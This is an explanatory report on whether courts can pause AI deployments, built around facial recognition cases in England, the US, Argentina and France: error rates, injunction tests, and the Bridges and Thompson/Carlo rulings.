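# Can courts pause AI deployments? What facial recognition litigation shows

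## How facial recognition works and what a court can order

Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into numbers and compares them with numbers made from other faces. Police forces use it to find suspects, shops use it to spot people they have banned, and social networks have used it to suggest names for people in photographs. Opponents have challenged it in court in Europe, the Americas, Russia and India, on grounds including human rights, privacy statutes and wrongful arrest. Few other AI systems have drawn so many lawsuits in so many countries, so the results are a fair guide to whether a judge can make an operator switch off an AI system, and for how long. The cases depend on how a search goes wrong and what a court has the power to order.

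### From a face to an alert

A search starts with an image from a camera, a phone or a file. The software finds the face, measures its features and converts them into what POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, calls a numerical template. It compares that template with others in a database and gives each pair a similarity score. The operator sets a threshold, usually a number between 0 and 1, and pairs that score at or above it are treated as possible matches. In most police systems, a person then looks at the two pictures and decides what to do.

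A higher threshold makes the software miss more of the people being sought, while a lower one produces more false matches, which pair images of two different people. In 2024 British police chiefs learned that the software they used to search stored photographs suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. Their national council raised the threshold to reduce the bias. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the share of searches returning a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. A court that reviews such a system is therefore reviewing its operator's choices, including the threshold, as well as its code.

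Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by in real time with a watchlist of stored faces. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists the settings for each deployment in London, with a match threshold of 0.64 and watchlists of roughly 15,000 to 19,000 faces. If a passer-by matches nobody on the watchlist, the software deletes their biometric template within microseconds, according to *Facial Recognition Technology Challenge Fails* (2026), a note from the barristers at 5 Essex Chambers. If there is a match, trained officers nearby decide whether to approach the person.

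In searches of stored images, police have a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV, and look for the same face in an archive. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the British system reports about 19 million custody photographs and around 25,000 searches a month. Some of these systems use no threshold and list the closest faces. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), from the US standards agency NIST, calls searches with a threshold of zero "investigation" and those with a higher threshold "identification".

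The human check matters most in these searches, because the result can lead straight to an arrest. British rules treat a match as intelligence, never as evidence, and require both a trained user and an investigating officer to look at it. But Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports an inspectorate's finding that some investigators did not know the rule, and that officers relied too heavily on the match in a small number of cases.

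Consumer photo services, most famously Facebook's, used the same technique to recognise a user's friends in uploaded pictures and suggest their names. Police don't act on these suggestions, but the company has to make and keep a template of each person it wants to recognise, and its users have sued over this.

### Small error rates and large crowds

Suppose a city scans ten million faces a year against a watchlist of 10,000 people, and its software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100 million comparisons. Each scanned face is compared with 10,000 others, so the chance of a false match is one in 10,000 per scan. Over the year, that produces about 1,000 false matches. Suppose also that 500 of the scanned faces belong to people on the list, and the software identifies 450 of them. The police then receive about 1,450 alerts, of which about 69% are for the wrong person. Doubling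 the watchlist would roughly double the number of false matches.

Good current systems do much better than the invented one. The Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 10 were false, or 0.0003% of the faces scanned. At that rate the invented city would have about 30 false matches a year. But a system can have the same false alert rate without making any correct matches. Big Brother Watch (2026), a British campaign group, reports in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* that by June 2026 British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces at London railway stations, with one false alert and no correct ones. That is also a false alert rate of 0.0003%. Presumably few people on the watchlist walked past. According to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026), the trial went on to scan more than 500,000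 faces without a second false match or any arrest directly from the technology.

An error rate means little unless one knows what the operator divided by. On 3 August 2026 the Metropolitan Police scanned about 3,500 faces in Cricklewood and had six alerts, one of them false. The force divided that one false alert by all the faces scanned and logged a false alert rate of 0.028%. For a person officers stopped that day because of an alert, the relevant rate is the share of alerts that were false, which was one in six.

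Average error rates also don't show who is misidentified. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten false alerts in the Metropolitan Police's 2024–25 figures involved people from Black ethnic backgrounds, which the force attributed to a very small sample. The evidence is firmer for searches of stored images. Wilding and Boffey report that at certain settings the British system produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women.

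### What a claimant must show

A claimant needs standing, a legal duty that binds the defendant, and a breach of that duty. *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), which governs emergency court orders in the United States, illustrates these requirements. In that case, the Supreme Court ruled on the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off southern California. Environmental groups said the sonar injured whales and other marine mammals.

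To have standing, the person suing must have a sufficient stake in the matter. US federal courts require an injury that is actual or imminent, that the defendant caused and that a court order could remedy. The stake can be modest. The claimants in *Winter* went on whale-watching trips, photographed the animals and studied them, and the Court accepted that those interests were properly before it. In English judicial review, a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether its policy is wise. The claimant needs only a "sufficient interest", which campaign groups can often show.

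Facial recognition makes standing hard to establish in two ways. People who walk past a live camera may never learn that it scanned them, and instantly deleting non-matches protects their privacy but also removes proof of the scan. People whom the police arrest after a false match have an obvious injury, but it is in the past. In *Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court refused an injunction against police chokeholds to a man whom officers had choked, because he could not show that they were likely to choke him again, though he could still sue for damages.

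The duty may come from a constitution, a human rights treaty or a statute. Some statutes let individuals sue for a breach themselves (a private right of action), while others leave enforcement to a regulator. What the duty requires also limits what the court will order. The environmental groups argued that the Navy had to write an environmental impact statement before the exercises. Chief Justice Roberts observed that this was a claim to a document and gave no ground for ending sonar training while the Navy wrote it. A police force that skipped an impact assessment or wrote its camera policy too vaguely can hope that a court will likewise order it to complete or correct the document but let it keep using the cameras.

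### The orders, from weakest to strongest

| Order | What the court does | Effect on the system |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | States that the conduct was unlawful, with no command to stop | It runs on unless the operator decides otherwise |
| Damages | Makes the defendant pay, sometimes a fixed sum per person or breach (statutory damages) | It runs on, at a price |
| Use condition | Limits who may use the system, where or how; settlements often contain one | It runs within the limits |
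| Interim injunction | Orders the defendant to do or stop something before final judgment | It stops, or runs under limits, until the court decides |
| Permanent injunction | Gives such an order at the end of the case, or approves one that the parties agreed | It stops or changes for as long as the order lasts |
| Deletion order | Makes the defendant destroy unlawfully collected data, sometimes with the models built from it | It loses what it needs to run |

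The ranking is rough, because a fixed sum per person, multiplied by millions of users, can worry a company more than an injunction that covers one product in one state. Countries also name and divide the orders differently. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Admin Court Judicial Review Guide* (2022) lists quashing orders, which cancel an unlawful decision, and prohibiting and mandatory orders, which forbid or compel an act, alongside declarations, injunctions and damages. A judge who quashes a police force's camera policy cancels the rules under which the force allowed itself to use the cameras, but the force can then write a better policy.

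### Stopping a system before judgment

Lawsuits often take years, so a claimant who wants a system switched off in the meantime needs an interim injunction. Americans call it a preliminary injunction, Argentines a *medida cautelar* and Brazilians a *tutela de urgência*.

Under *Winter*, a claimant in a US federal court must establish that he is likely to win the case, that he is likely to suffer irreparable harm (harm that a later judgment could not put right) without the order, that the balance of equities (the hardship to each side) tips in his favour, and that the order is in the public interest. The lower courts had held that a claimant with a strong case need show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court called that too lenient because an injunction is an extraordinary remedy and requires a clear showing that harm is likely.

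This is a steep demand given the error rates above. If errors fall at random at 0.0003% per scan, someone who walks past a camera on 250 working days has less than a one in a thousand chance of a false match in a year. Errors aren't quite random, because a person who resembles someone on the list will set off the alarm repeatedly. The difficulty of showing a likely false match is one reason challengers to live cameras tend to argue that the scan itself is the injury.

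The Navy's need for realistic training decided *Winter*, not the "possibility" ruling. Roberts held that this need outweighed whatever harm the claimants could prove, so he found it unnecessary to settle the dispute over harm. The trial judge had found irreparable harm to a "near certainty", and the appeal court read the Navy's own figures as implying 564 physical injuries to marine mammals. The Navy answered that forty years of sonar training there had produced no documented injury. Roberts deferred to senior officers' predictions of how the restrictions would affect training. The appeal court had dismissed those predictions as speculative because the Navy had never trained under such limits. Roberts replied that this is nearly always true when someone sues to change a defendant's conduct. Claimants must therefore show that harm is likely, while courts give the operator the benefit of the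 doubt when it predicts disruption, at least when the operator is the military.

The ruling left two questions open. Roberts remarked that the Navy was not carrying on "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects", so litigants can still argue that a court should treat a novel technology differently. Brown and Fazio note in *Ecology Law Quarterly* that the majority did not directly address the "sliding scale", under which a very strong showing on one factor can make up for a weaker one on another.

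English courts start with a lower threshold. The claimant must show a serious issue to be tried, meaning a real prospect of success, and the judge then considers the balance of convenience. Chambers' *Public and Administrative Law 2025* (2025), a practitioners' guide, describes this second stage as weighing the harm to the claimant if the judge refuses the order and the claim later succeeds against the harm to the defendant if the judge grants it and the claim fails. Mandatory orders, which compel a public body to act, require a "strong prima facie case", according to the Administrative Court's guide, as quoted by Local Government Lawyer. The scope of that stricter rule is disputed. In December 2025 the Court of Appeal refused to apply it to young migrants who challenge official findings about their age, as Gardner and Ferrin report. An order to switch cameras off forbids an act instead of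 compelling one, so the ordinary test should apply.

In Argentina and Brazil, the judge looks for a plausible right and for danger in delay, the risk that the final judgment will come too late to be useful. Unlike in the United States, the claimant does not have to show at this stage that they will probably win. Judges also weigh the public interest when the defendant is the state. Still, of the three tests, this one is the easiest to meet for a claimant who cannot yet identify a victim.

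### When a win leaves the system running

In this report, a pause is a court order that stops a system until the operator meets a condition or the court decides the case. Examples are an interim injunction that turns cameras off and a final order that keeps them off until the police complete an impact assessment. Declarations and awards of damages do not count, even if the defendant then gives up the system voluntarily. Conditions on how a system is used do not count either, because the system keeps running.

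Governments can also force a stop without a judge. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's AI models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored full access by 1 July, after training a filter against the weakness that worried the government. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) uses the episode to argue that stopping an AI system depends as much on who has the authority to stop it, and on what evidence, as on any off switch. He adds that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere.

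The sonar case shows how a court-ordered pause can be weakened in stages. The trial judge first banned the sonar outright for the remaining exercises. The appeal court suspended the ban while it heard the Navy's appeal, then agreed that some order was justified but found a total ban too broad. The judge replaced the ban with six conditions on the sonar's use. The Navy contested only the two most burdensome and sought help from the executive branch. The President exempted the exercises from one of the statutes, and a White House council approved alternative arrangements under another. The lower courts still kept the two conditions in place, but the Supreme Court struck them down, leaving the four that the Navy had chosen not to contest.

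A ruling also binds only the parties to it, even if it influences others. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police's rules for using live facial recognition gave too little protection against arbitrary use. The defect was in that force's rules, and other forces could write different ones. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using the technology, and that spring a court upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy for London.

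## Human rights challenges to police cameras in England and Wales

Campaigners have taken two British police forces to court over live facial recognition. Ed Bridges won against South Wales Police in 2020, and Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo lost to the Metropolitan Police in April 2026. Both cases rested mainly on the European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts apply under the Human Rights Act 1998. No judge in either case ordered a force to switch its cameras off.

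### What quality of law means

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A public authority may interfere with it only "in accordance with the law", and only where this is necessary for a purpose such as preventing crime. To be necessary, the interference must be proportionate, meaning that its benefit justifies the intrusion. To be "in accordance with the law", it needs more than a legal power behind it. People must be able to find and understand the rules and foresee roughly when officials will use the power, and the rules must protect them against arbitrary decisions. Lawyers call this requirement "quality of law". A police force's published policy can satisfy it, but the rules must be more precise when the power is more intrusive.

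In the London case, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026), judges Holgate and Farbey illustrated the test with two stop-and-search cases. In *Gillan v United Kingdom* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a counter-terrorism power that let an officer stop anyone on a hunch. In *Roberts* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld a power to search for weapons because police could use it only in a defined area, for a limited time and on recorded grounds backed by evidence. A very broad power can therefore pass the test if clear criteria govern its use, and a force that fails can usually comply by writing better rules.

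The European court has since applied Article 8 to facial recognition itself, in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). Article 8 binds public bodies, so the British dispute over Clearview AI, a private company, is about data protection law instead. Clearview was still contesting a regulator's fine in October 2026, according to Burt's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (2026).

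### Bridges v South Wales Police

South Wales Police led the national trials of live facial recognition. It used the cameras about 50 times at various large public events between May 2017 and April 2019, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff backed by the campaign group Liberty, said the cameras had captured him twice, in a shopping street just before Christmas 2017 and at a protest outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. Nobody could check this, because the software deleted unmatched faces at once. The force accepted his account "for pragmatic reasons" and did not dispute his standing. If it had, the lack of proof could have been a serious obstacle to his claim.

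In September 2019 the High Court dismissed his claim. The judges agreed that scanning a face interferes with private life, even if the software holds the data only for a moment. But they held that the common law gave the police the power to do it, and that data protection legislation, a government code of practice on surveillance cameras and the force's own documents together set adequate limits. They also found both deployments proportionate. In the shopping street, the system had produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and officers had made two arrests. At the exhibition, it had correctly identified a woman who had been convicted of making a false bomb report at the previous year's event.

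Bridges appealed on five grounds, and the Court of Appeal upheld three of them in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). *Judgment in Bridges* (2020), a barristers' note from Deka Chambers, called the result "a narrow victory".

The main defect was that individual officers had too much choice over whom to look for and where. The force's privacy assessment listed suspects, people wanted on warrants, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges observed that this last category could cover anyone of interest to the police. None of the force's documents stated where officers were allowed to put the cameras. The force could point only to a description of where it had already used them, such as concerts, sporting events and indoor arenas. The judges noted, for example, that nothing required reasonable grounds for thinking that people on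 the watchlist would be at the chosen location.

The judges considered live facial recognition more intrusive than police photographs or CCTV, because the technology was new, processed sensitive data automatically and captured large numbers of people in whom the police had no interest. They considered it less intrusive than keeping the fingerprints and DNA of people who had never been convicted. They called the instant deletion of unmatched faces "crucial" and hoped police rules would require it, not just describe it. They declined to draft a policy for the force.

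Bridges lost the argument on proportionality. The judges didn't need to decide it, because they had already found the rules inadequate, but they had heard full argument and gave their view. His barrister, Dan Squires, said the court should weigh the effect on everyone who had passed the cameras, not on Bridges alone. The judges replied that the effect on each person was negligible, and that a negligible effect does not become weightier because other people experience it too. That answer is discouraging for anyone who wants to stop a system that does a little harm to many people, but there may be a way round it. The judges accepted that a court might properly count everyone if the challenge were to a general policy, whereas Bridges had complained of what the police did to him on two particular days.

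**The impact assessment.** Data protection law required the force to assess the risks to people's rights before using the system. The force's assessment mentioned Article 8 but was based on the assumption that its use of the cameras complied with it. Because the use did not comply, the assessment was also deficient. A related complaint, that the force lacked an adequate policy document for handling sensitive data, failed. Both deployments took place before the law required the document, and when the first court heard the case, the regulator had not yet published guidance on what it should contain.

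The equality duty requires British public bodies to consider how their decisions might affect people of different races and sexes. Bridges argued that the force had never properly checked whether the software was biased, without alleging that it was. The force relied on an officer's review of 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. False alerts made up 66% of the alerts for men and 82% of those for women. The officer attributed many of the errors for women to two faces on the watchlist with very generic features, and concluded that he had seen no bias. The judges pointed out that he didn't know the race or sex of the people who had passed without setting off an alert, so he could not have calculated error rates for each group. The supplier would not release details of its training data, which it regarded as commercially sensitive. An officer checked each match, but this did not help the force's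 case because people also make mistakes when they identify strangers.

Tomlinson (2020), a barrister writing about the Bridges case, called it the first successful legal challenge to the technology. The court granted a declaration. Bridges had asked for declarations and damages, not an injunction, so the case doesn't show how the judges would have responded to a request to turn the cameras off. South Wales Police stopped using them after the ruling, although no order required it to. The pandemic had already closed most of the events where it used them, so the effect of the judgment is hard to isolate. The force adopted new rules and improved its documents in response, and by May 2023, less than three years after the ruling, it was scanning crowds in Cardiff again when Beyoncé performed there.

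### A false match at London Bridge

On 23 February 2024, Metropolitan Police cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson with his brother. Thompson, a 39-year-old Black Londoner, volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people out of gangs. His brother was on the watchlist for breaching bail after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson. Police present human checks as the safeguard against false matches. In this case the check prevented an arrest, but officers who doubted the match still questioned Thompson, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, which supported his case, the stop lasted more than 20 minutes and officers inspected him for scars and tattoos.

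Thompson sued that May with Silkie Carlo, the group's director. Carlo had stayed away from a demonstration at the King's Coronation because police planned to use the cameras there. The Metropolitan Police did not dispute that both could bring a claim. Eleven days after they filed the claim, the force asked them to suspend the case while it reviewed its policy. They refused, but a judge suspended the case until September, and the cameras stayed in use.

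The force published a new policy on 11 September 2024. Thompson then settled his complaint about the stop for an undisclosed sum, and he and Carlo changed their case to challenge the new policy. As a result, no court ruled on the earlier policy, under which officers had stopped him.

The remaining claim was narrow. Thompson and Carlo accepted that the police had the power to use live facial recognition and that some uses were lawful. They did not invoke the equality duty or argue that the force's use was disproportionate. They argued only that the policy left officers too much discretion, so that it lacked quality of law under Article 8 and under Articles 10 and 11, which protect free expression and assembly. The choice was presumably tactical. Squires represented them, as he had Bridges, who won on discretion in 2020 but lost on proportionality.

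### The policy the judges upheld

Under the September 2024 policy, the Metropolitan Police may use live facial recognition in three "use cases":

- at hotspots, which are small areas with high or fast-rising crime or places where missing people are likely to be;
- to protect critical national infrastructure, or public events where intelligence points to a threat, as at Heathrow and the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025;
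- where specific intelligence suggests that a particular person who qualifies for a watchlist will be at a particular place.

The dispute centred on crime hotspots. The force divides London into a fixed grid of hexagons, each 400 metres from corner to corner. It scores each hexagon on the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused and the number of days on which they happened, then adjusts the score for neighbouring hexagons to reduce the effect of where the boundaries fall. A hexagon qualifies if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime there is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command. Officers can also put cameras on access routes within about 300 metres of a hotspot. Because hexagons are compared only with others in the same command, every command has hotspots, however little crime it has.

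The policy also specifies who can be on a hotspot watchlist. Some categories depend on the place, such as local suspects in the types of offence that an authorising officer has approved for that hotspot. The many possible offence types range from theft to modern slavery and include immigration offences. Other categories have no connection with the place, including people wanted by the courts and suspects in serious crimes anywhere in London. A senior officer must find each deployment proportionate before it goes ahead, and must refuse it if a less intrusive method would work. Officers have to consider whether the cameras would deter people from protesting, worshipping or visiting a clinic.

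Squires objected that the scheme let officers designate a hotspot partly from "operational experience", which he called too subjective. The judges replied that the phrase meant the whole force's knowledge, applied to a specific question about crime rates, not one officer's hunch. He also argued that nothing stopped the police from searching in north-east London for someone who lived and offended in the south-west. The judges accepted that some watchlist categories had no link to the location but thought the limits on purpose and the proportionality check were enough. They said that as long as a watchlist could find some people at a hotspot, adding others to it caused no more intrusion on the innocent.

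That last step is doubtful on the evidence in the judgment. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the force's software in 2023 at a threshold of 0.6. The software wrongly matched about one passer-by in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000, and about one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. Thompson would have walked past undisturbed if his brother had not been on the list. The force's current threshold of 0.64 lowers the risk of a false match, but a longer list still raises it.

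The comparison shows why the judges described the policy as "a long way from" the one in *Bridges*, and how much the scale had changed.

| | South Wales Police, 2017–2019 | Metropolitan Police, from September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could be on a watchlist | Suspects, wanted and vulnerable people, and "other persons where intelligence is required" | Listed categories for each use case |
| Where cameras could go | No criteria | Hotspots, security operations and places named in specific intelligence |
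| Size of watchlist | 400 to 800 people | 15,537 people on average, to May 2025 |
| Ruling | Rules too vague (2020) | Rules clear enough (2026) |

The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public watchdog that took part in the case, asked the judges to reconsider how intrusive live facial recognition is, given developments since 2020. The judges saw no evidence that the technology or anything else material had changed significantly. Watchlists had become roughly 20 to 40 times longer. But *Bridges* requires more precise rules for a more intrusive power based on how the police obtain and use each person's data, and the judges looked at that process more than at its scale.

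### The evidence they refused

Thompson and Carlo wanted to prove that the hotspot rule allowed cameras almost anywhere. They commissioned Martin Utley, a professor who applies mathematical modelling to health care, to measure how much of London it covered. He first estimated 85%, with 47% inside hotspots and 38% on access routes. The police objected that he had counted back gardens and the Thames, so he looked only at roads, tracks and paths and arrived at 62%. The force's own model produced 7.6%. The last two figures conflict less than they seem to, because the police measured usable public space in hotspots as a share of all London, including buildings, while Utley's figure appears to be a share of its roads.

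Holgate and Farbey refused to admit his reports. He had modelled one criterion and ignored the others that limit where cameras can go. He had not studied how busy the places were, although the claimants argued that police could pick any crowded spot. The force showed that hotspots included both Westfield shopping centre, at 97 faces a minute, and Thornton Heath, at fewer than nine, while busy places such as Tower Bridge and the Science Museum did not qualify. Above all, the judges saw no inherent link between the area a policy covers and its lawfulness, since even a policy covering most of London could have clear criteria.

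The judges also refused two of Carlo's witness statements, mostly because she had given opinions and argument instead of facts, and one of the force's statements in reply. Farbey compared the exchange of evidence to a game of ping pong. The reasoning about area is a sound application of the quality of law test. It also means that a claimant who challenges only the wording of a power gains little by measuring how far the power reaches. The judges noted that Utley's figures followed from the decision to use the top quarter rather than, say, the top tenth, and that nobody had challenged that decision. A proportionality claim could have challenged it.

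A more concrete complaint failed for the same reason. The force's records showed watchlists of exactly the same size on different occasions, which suggested that officers had reused a list in different places. The judges agreed that the matching sizes were hard to explain as coincidence, but the claim challenged the policy itself, not how the police applied it.

### Did Bridges teach police how to write a lawful policy?

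The 2020 ruling arguably left later claimants with less to ask for. It identified two gaps in the rules, who could be put on a watchlist and where cameras could be used, and the Metropolitan Police filled both in its 2024 policy. Squires, the barrister for Bridges, had also proposed a list of safeguards, including that police use the cameras only where they reasonably suspected a wanted person would be, and only to look for serious criminals. Neither court considered these safeguards necessary. In the 2026 case, Holgate and Farbey remarked that Squires had not suggested any specific safeguard that was missing.

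In February 2024, three and a half years after *Bridges*, however, the Metropolitan Police was still operating under what the judges called its initial policy framework. The force later accepted that parts of its earlier documents were unclear and could give the impression of a more permissive approach than it intended. Big Brother Watch credits its lawsuit with the policy change, but the force had decided on 14 March 2024 to review the policy, three weeks after officers stopped Thompson and ten weeks before he sued. The prospect of a suit may still have influenced the decision.

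Supporters of the police position can reply that the new rules are stricter as well as better worded. Even Big Brother Watch acknowledges that the force removed broad watchlist categories for people at "risk of harm", "victims" and "associates" of others on the list. The restriction is real but incomplete, because police can still list victims of serious crime and vulnerable people if specific intelligence places them at the location. The 2024 policy also gives claimants a published rule to enforce if an officer puts a camera outside the permitted places, which they didn't have in South Wales in 2017.

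The Metropolitan Police's policy does not require officers to have reason to think that anyone on a hotspot watchlist is nearby. In 2020, the judges gave that requirement as an example of a rule that was missing. They also suggested that clear rules on who was on the list might settle where the cameras should go. The Metropolitan Police has clear rules on both, though they are only loosely connected, and the High Court accepted that. From these two cases, it seems that a force needs criteria for whom it looks for and where, but that those criteria can be broad.

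Neither case settled whether live facial recognition on London's scale is necessary, as William Page, a law lecturer at the University of Birmingham, points out on Inforrm, a media law blog. He also thinks the claimants missed an opportunity on discrimination. Squires suggested that the policy could concentrate cameras in areas with large ethnic minority populations, but the judges found the argument too thin to accept. They did say that a policy with a discriminatory effect could fail the quality of law test. The BBC reported that most false alerts in one year involved Black people. A fuller claim might use this kind of evidence, though the sample was very small.

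The High Court considered necessity in 2019 and found that the two Cardiff deployments were strictly necessary for law enforcement. The appeal judges saw no error in its view that the deployments struck a fair balance. Those rulings concerned short operations with watchlists of under 1,000 people, so they offer limited support for a force that scans millions of faces a year.

### What the police say the cameras achieve

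The Metropolitan Police's statement on the ruling, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, reports more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, with more than 1,400 people charged or cautioned. It also reports that in the past year cameras scanned over three million faces and produced 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. These are the force's own figures, and the judges did not have to test them because effectiveness was not in issue. Big Brother Watch puts the year's total at 4.2 million faces, though the two totals may cover different twelve-month periods.

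The evidence in court was more detailed. From January to early September 2024, the period that includes Thompson's stop, there was one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of alerts were false. Over the rest of the year, the force recorded 453 alerts, none of them false. In 2025, up to 10 October, there were 12 false alerts. Officers did not approach the person in four of these cases and presumably did in the other eight. The improvement in late 2024 coincided with the new policy, but the force had also raised its threshold in July, which is the likelier cause.

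The statistics are less informative about benefits. An arrest count includes people whom officers would have found anyway, and it doesn't show what the same officers could have done elsewhere. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's statistician analysed 130 deployments that scanned 1.7 million faces between September 2024 and May 2025. The average deployment identified 0.06% of the people on its watchlist, or about nine. Whether identifying nine people justifies scanning some 13,000 is a question of proportionality, which the claimants had not raised.

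### The appeal and the expansion

Thompson wants to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for this after the judgment. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that a court had given permission to appeal or heard the case. Even a successful appeal might not stop the cameras. The Metropolitan Police also argued that, even if its policy was defective, the court should refuse any remedy because the outcome for Thompson and Carlo would very probably have been the same under a better policy. English judges must normally refuse a remedy in that situation. Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim without having to decide this point, so the police could raise it again.

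Meanwhile the force has moved from vans to fixed cameras. In a six-month trial in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people walked past cameras on lampposts and other street furniture, and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 passers-by, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). In June 2026 the force announced similar cameras for the West End and Soho by the end of the year. The Commissioner, Mark Rowley, argued that policing would fail unless police were allowed to use technology to keep pace with criminals (Digital Journal, *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, 2026). By October the plan included permanent cameras from December on Oxford Street, one of Europe's busiest shopping streets, according to the news digest Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026).

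Croydon already had permanent cameras when Thompson and Carlo's case came to court, but the judges declined to consider the consequences of permanent systems, calling that speculation. A future claimant could argue that the 2024 policy does not suit such cameras. The policy is written for separate deployments, each with its own authorisation and a watchlist that officers delete within 24 hours, and it is unclear how much those checks would constrain a camera that stays on the same lamppost all year.

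In late November the Metropolitan Police also began a six-month trial that gives 100 officers facial recognition on their mobile devices to identify people on the spot, according to the campaign group Privacy International (2026). The April ruling concerned a policy for cameras that scan passers-by against a watchlist, so it presumably does not cover an officer who points a phone at one person.

The Home Office is also extending facial recognition to immigration control. Crow's Nest reported in October that Border Force, the department's border agency, had launched the technology. The Metropolitan Police's victory does not make Border Force's use of it lawful. Immigration officers need their own rules, which under *Bridges* must make clear whom officers can look for and where.

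Parliament may set common rules before the courts hear another case. The government closed a consultation on police biometrics in February 2026 and has promised legislation. According to Big Brother Watch, it has also committed to a fivefold increase in the use of the technology.

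## Court-ordered suspensions in Argentina, Brazil and France

Judges in Buenos Aires and São Paulo have ordered operators to stop analysing faces, and a court in Marseille cancelled a facial recognition scheme for schools before it began. No English judge has ordered a police force to switch off its cameras. The Buenos Aires suspension dates from April 2022 and was still in place four years later, according to Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026), while a judge's suspension of São Paulo's city camera purchase lasted only days.

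### The fugitive search system in Buenos Aires

In April 2019 the Buenos Aires city government began using live facial recognition to search for fugitives. According to *Controles al reconocimiento facial* (Abel, 2026), the mayor, Horacio Rodríguez Larreta, presented the system at an event with other Latin American mayors, and the city promised to use it only to find fugitives.

The watchlist came from CONARC, a national database of arrest warrants and of defendants who have failed to appear in court. CONARC holds names and identity numbers but no photographs. Every morning the city's software collected the latest additions and removals and used each new identity number to get a photograph from RENAPER, the national identity registry. The software could run on up to 300 of the city's 9,500 cameras at a time. When it raised an alert, an operator radioed a nearby officer, who stopped the person,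 checked their identity and asked the relevant court whether to detain them.

In 2020 ODIA, an Argentine digital rights group, asked the city's administrative courts to strike down the rules behind the system. It used an *amparo*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights that associations can bring on behalf of a whole group, so it didn't have to find someone the cameras had scanned. ODIA argued that the system affected everyone in the city and that one case should therefore settle the matter for all of them. Two residents and CELS, a human rights organisation, later joined the case.

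The city objected that the claimants had shown no injury that set them apart from other residents and were asking a court to judge a law in the abstract. That objection might well have ended the case in a US federal court. In August 2021 the appeal chamber rejected it for ODIA, because the group had alleged discrimination and breaches of privacy and data protection, which was enough under the city's constitution to have its case heard.

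### Evidence the judge collected himself

When the request for an interim suspension came before Judge Roberto Gallardo in late 2021, the evidence for it was thin. A public prosecutor, whose opinion the court has to seek in such cases, thought the system was proportionate because it held face data only for people on the wanted list. She saw no proof of discrimination, and she accepted the city's explanation that wrongful stops came from mistakes in the national database. ODIA's main figure on effectiveness was also weak, because it divided the 1,648 people handed over to the courts through October 2019 by the 3,059 alerts raised only through mid-August.

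Gallardo agreed that the request depended on evidence, and he used a procedural power to gather it himself. He sent questions to ministries, the city's ombudsman, the legislature and the criminal courts, and visited the police monitoring centre. The city tried to have him removed, complaining that he was doing the claimants' work and looking for an excuse to grant the order. The appeal chamber refused to remove him in December 2021.

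Gallardo set out his findings in his order, *Observatorio de Derecho Informatico Argentino O.D.I.A. sobre otros procesos incidentales* (2022). A 2020 city law had provided for a committee of legislators to monitor the system, but more than a year later nobody had set it up. The same law required the security ministry to send the ombudsman technical information at least once a year, and the ombudsman had received none. The ministry's internal auditor had played no part. Gallardo asked the ministry whether it had studied the effect on personal data before the launch, and it did not answer. An official had earlier referred to tests that reduced the error rate, but nobody would specify what they were.

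The director of the national records office that runs CONARC warned that the city's use of the database could lead to wrongful detentions, because some records contained false or mistaken personal details and courts could be slow to report cancelled warrants. Most of the criminal courts' replies did not help the city's case either. Of the 17 courts whose replies Gallardo listed, nine had not used the facial recognition system, five had no records or relevant data, and three called it useful.

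Gallardo asked RENAPER for a list of everyone whose face data it had sent to the city. The list showed about 9.9 million requests between April 2019 and March 2022. (Gallardo described this period as less than two years, but the dates span almost three.) CONARC listed only 35,000 to 40,000 people. RENAPER's list included the president, the vice president, judges, journalists, business leaders and the head of the Grandmothers of the Plaza de Mayo, who search for children taken during the dictatorship. Javier Milei, then a member of congress and now president, appeared more than 30 times.

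The 9.9 million figure is less conclusive than it looks because it could include ordinary police identity checks. RENAPER explained that the ministry had a single connection to its records and that the list covered every kind of query without recording the purpose. About half a million of the requests date from late December 2021 to early March 2022, when by every account the facial recognition was off. One of the people with the most requests was a city police officer who had disappeared, so the police had an obvious reason to look him up.

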